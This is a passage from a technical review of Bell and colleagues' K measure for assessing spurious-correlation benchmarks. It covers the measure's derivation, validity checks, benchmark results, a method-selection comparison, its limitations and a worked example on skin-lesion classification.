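- ERM failure: a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for a method to solve. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
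- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones. The idea comes from measurement theory, where two tests of the same quality should give similar results.

A benchmark can have low discriminative power because all the methods work or because they all fail. A high standard deviation across methods can also mislead when a few methods account for much of it. In Yang and colleagues' results with full labels, the standard deviation on NICO++ is 5.8 points, but it falls to 3.1 without DFR and ReWeightCRT.

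Testing convergent validity requires defining when two benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They expect this to depend on how strongly the label and attribute are linked, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. Mutual information measures only the first of these, so it would not change if random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds.

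Later work also suggests that statistics of the data alone are not enough to establish what a benchmark measures. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on selected parts of ten datasets. They measured the bias of each selection as the largest value of $P(a\mid y)/P(a)$ over all attribute values $a$ and labels $y$. Less biased selections did not reliably give higher worst-group accuracy. For example, with 40% of the CivilComments data, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% for a random selection and 72.0% for a group-balanced one.

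### Deriving K

Bell and colleagues instead compare two trained models. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary model, free to use the spurious correlation. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with a weight on each example that discourages it from doing so:

$$w_i=\frac{N}{N_{a_i,y_i}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $N_{a_i,y_i}$ is the number in the same group as example $i$. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of $4{,}795/56\approx86$ and a landbird on land gets about 1.4, so every group has the same total weight.

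To compare how well the two models explain the worst group's labels $Y$, given its inputs $X$, one can apply Bayes' theorem to each model and divide:

$$\frac{P(M_{\text{RW}}\mid Y,X)}{P(M_{\text{ERM}}\mid Y,X)}=\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{ERM}})}\cdot\frac{P(M_{\text{RW}})}{P(M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

The first ratio on the right shows how far the data should shift belief toward the reweighted model. Bell and colleagues call it a Bayes factor, and $K$ is its logarithm:

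$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$K$ is strictly a log likelihood ratio, because it uses one trained network on each side. A Bayes factor would average over all the parameter values each model could have.

If the examples are independent, each likelihood is a product over examples, and its logarithm is a sum. Such a sum would grow with the size of the group. The published values lie between −0.47 and 2.39, which makes sense only as an average per example. On that reading, with $m$ examples in the worst group,

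$$K=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_{\text{RW}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i\mid x_i)}=L_{\text{ERM}}-L_{\text{RW}},$$

where $L$ is a model's average cross-entropy loss on that group. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds, so the reweighted model gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as ERM does, taking the geometric mean. For CelebA, where $K$ is 2.39, the factor is about 11.

### Checks on altered datasets

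Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds and CelebA to see whether $K$ changes as it should. They strengthened the correlation in both datasets, keeping the total number of CelebA images constant. They made the other changes only to Waterbirds.

| Change | Effect on $K$ |
|---|---|
| Stronger link between label and attribute | Rises |
| More noise in the background, with a link present | Falls |
| Plain gray background, with a link present | Falls to a similar level as with full noise |
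| More noise in the background, with no link | Does not fall |
| More noise on the bird | Rises |
| More random errors in the background labels | Becomes less able to detect the correlation |

They also built two new datasets. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds with urban and rural ones and has the same $K$ as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with region as the attribute. Each group has the same number of images as in Waterbirds, so the link between label and attribute is equally strong, but a simple classifier trained on pretrained features could not identify the region better than chance. The $K$ of this dataset is only 0.22, which is good evidence that $K$ reflects whether a model can use the attribute.

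Changing how $K$ was calculated made little difference overall. Values based on GroupDRO instead of reweighting correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and values from other learning rates and batch sizes correlated at above 0.9.

### Which benchmarks pass

Bell and colleagues test convergent validity by correlating one benchmark with each of the others across methods. They then fit a line relating these correlations to the difference in $K$. The last column of the table gives the drop in correlation per unit of difference, so a higher value means greater convergent validity.

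| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
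| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests. ImageNetBG fails all three, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues set no numerical cutoffs, and some verdicts depend on small differences. For example, ImageNetBG fails the discriminative power test with 2.16 points, but MetaShift passes with 2.95.

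ImageNetBG fails partly because of how SubpopBench uses it. SubpopBench treats its classes, which are equal in size, as the groups, so reweighting changes nothing and $K$ must be close to zero whether or not models rely on the background.

The ERM failure value of 0.65 is also hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' full-label results. There, ERM averages 88.4% over nine equally large classes and scores 81.0% on the worst one, so the standard deviation across classes must be at least 2.6 points.

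The evidence against MultiNLI is weak too. Bell and colleagues calculated $K$ with ResNet-50 for images and with BERT, a language model, for text. They leave CivilComments out of one analysis because, they say, values from different models are not comparable. But they assess MultiNLI's convergent validity by comparing it with all the other datasets, nearly all of which contain images. A text-only comparison would not be enough to fit a line, because only one other dataset contains text. Bell and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers have repurposed MultiNLI, not of the dataset itself.

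A benchmark can pass these tests and still be unacceptable for other reasons. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its annotators assigned each person one of two genders by appearance.

### Does the method choose better?

Bell and colleagues tested three ways to choose a method for a new dataset. The first averages results over all the benchmarks, which selects GroupDRO. The second averages over only the valid benchmarks, which selects ReSample, a method that draws equally from every group. The third uses whichever method did best on the valid benchmark whose $K$ is closest to the new dataset's. They treated each valid benchmark in turn as the new dataset, and did the same with Dollar Street, a set of household photographs grouped by world region.

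| New dataset | GroupDRO | ReSample | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert | CBLoss | **87.41** |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | **74.21** | Citybirds | ReWeight | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | **89.46** | 88.16 | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.52 |
| CivilComments | **72.53** | 72.50 | – | – | – |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds | LISA | **71.09** |
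| MetaShift | 75.90 | **80.00** | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | **35.56** | MetaShift | ReSample | **35.56** |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds | ReWeight | **86.68** |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++ | Focal | **59.25** |

ReSample beats GroupDRO on six of the nine datasets, but by less than a point on three of those six. If the two methods were equally good, ReSample would win on at least six of the nine datasets about 25% of the time.

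The comparison's design also favors ReSample. Each average is used to select one method for the whole table, so it appears to include the datasets used for the test. Every dataset in the table except Dollar Street is one of the valid benchmarks, and ReSample was selected because it has the highest average on those. Only Dollar Street tests ReSample on data that wasn't used to select it, and ReSample leads there by 0.16 points.

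ReSample's largest lead, 4.1 points on MetaShift, may also depend on how the models were selected or trained. Both methods score 85.6% on that dataset in Yang and colleagues' results with full labels.

Choosing by the closest $K$ gives the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. It ties with ReSample on NICO++, where both rules choose the same method. It leads by 0.10 points on Colored MNIST, 0.19 on CelebA, 0.44 on Dollar Street and 1.11 on Waterbirds. But it trails ReSample by 7.69 points on MetaShift.

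Over these eight datasets, mean accuracy is 72.3% for ReSample, 71.8% for the closest-benchmark rule and 71.5% for GroupDRO. Without MetaShift, the closest-benchmark rule ranks first, so one dataset determines the order, as in other rankings by mean score. The averaging rules also have an advantage because they appear to use results from the test dataset, while the closest-benchmark rule does not. The comparison therefore suggests that similarity may be useful, but does not establish that choosing by $K$ improves results.

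### Limits of K

No independent replication of the method seems to have been published. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues argue in *Spawrious* that some earlier spurious-correlation benchmarks are saturated, and that some link only single attributes to single classes, never groups of attributes to groups of classes. None of the three requirements tests whether a benchmark includes these links between groups.

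A benchmark can have a high $K$ without a spurious correlation. CheXpert's $K$ is 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds, although race and gender carry almost no information about its labels (normalized mutual information below 0.001). Class imbalance is a likely reason, because weighting groups equally also balances the classes, which multiplies the odds of the rarer label, "no finding", by about nine.

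Suppose ERM gives a healthy patient's X-ray a 20% chance of being normal. Reweighting raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. This gives $K=\log(0.69/0.20)\approx1.24$, even though the attribute and the label are not linked. One way to separate the effect of class imbalance from the effect of such a link would be to replace ERM in the formula with a model reweighted only by class.

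The method also assumes that benchmarks with similar values of $K$ should agree. If two disagree, one may be invalid or $K$ may leave out something that matters, and the test cannot show which. Citybirds complicates the test further because Bell and colleagues built it as a near-copy of Waterbirds, so each has the other as a very similar benchmark with almost the same $K$.

A benchmark can be counted as valid without measuring what it claims. Bell and colleagues count NICO++ as valid, but its $K$ is −0.47, which means reweighting makes predictions for the worst group worse. They acknowledge that spurious correlation is not its main difficulty. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the shift must penalize models that use the shortcut.

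Colored MNIST is the closest benchmark to MetaShift, but NICO++ is only 0.03 further away. Two versions of $K$ with a correlation of 0.97 still typically differ by about 0.2, if their values vary as much as those of the 11 benchmarks. Another reasonable way of calculating $K$ could therefore make a different benchmark the closest.

$K$ needs group labels in both the training and test data, and errors in those labels weaken it. It also needs a model trained on the benchmark's own data, so it is unsuitable for large pretrained models used without further training. Yang, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark for vision-language models from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. This guarantees that GPT-4o fails, but other models may fail on different questions.

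### Applying the procedure to a new dataset

Suppose a hospital wants to classify skin photographs and suspects that its model relies on rulers, which doctors often place next to suspicious moles. With this procedure, its developers would:

1. Record whether each photograph shows a ruler, and form four groups from ruler and diagnosis. Every group needs enough test images for a reliable loss.
2. Train a ResNet-50 with ERM and another with group weights, using the same learning rate and batch size for both.
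3. Calculate both losses on the worst group. If ERM's loss is 1.6 and the reweighted model's is 0.7, then $K=0.9$.
4. Repeat the training with several seeds and resample the test images to estimate the uncertainty. Suppose the plausible range is 0.6 to 1.2.
5. Compare this range with the valid image benchmarks. Colored MNIST (0.80) is the closest to 0.9. Above 1.06, Waterbirds and Citybirds (both 1.32) are closer.
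6. List the best methods on all the benchmarks that remain plausible. These are LISA for Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, and ReWeight for Citybirds.
7. Tune those methods, along with ERM and ReSample, and compare them on the hospital's own validation data.

A value of $K$ near zero would suggest that group reweighting does little for the worst group. The developers should then look for other causes, such as blurred images or too few examples of a rare disease. Bell and colleagues similarly argue that because Dollar Street has a low $K$, methods for spurious correlations may do little to reduce the differences in accuracy between regions.

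The procedure's main benefit is saving computation. SubpopBench's tuning rules require 19 training runs per method, so testing all 22 methods in Bell and colleagues' study would take 418 runs, while calculating $K$ takes two per seed. But developers who can calculate $K$ already have the group labels needed to compare methods directly. If they have the compute for the extra runs, testing the methods on their own data gives better evidence than a ranking from another dataset with a similar $K$.
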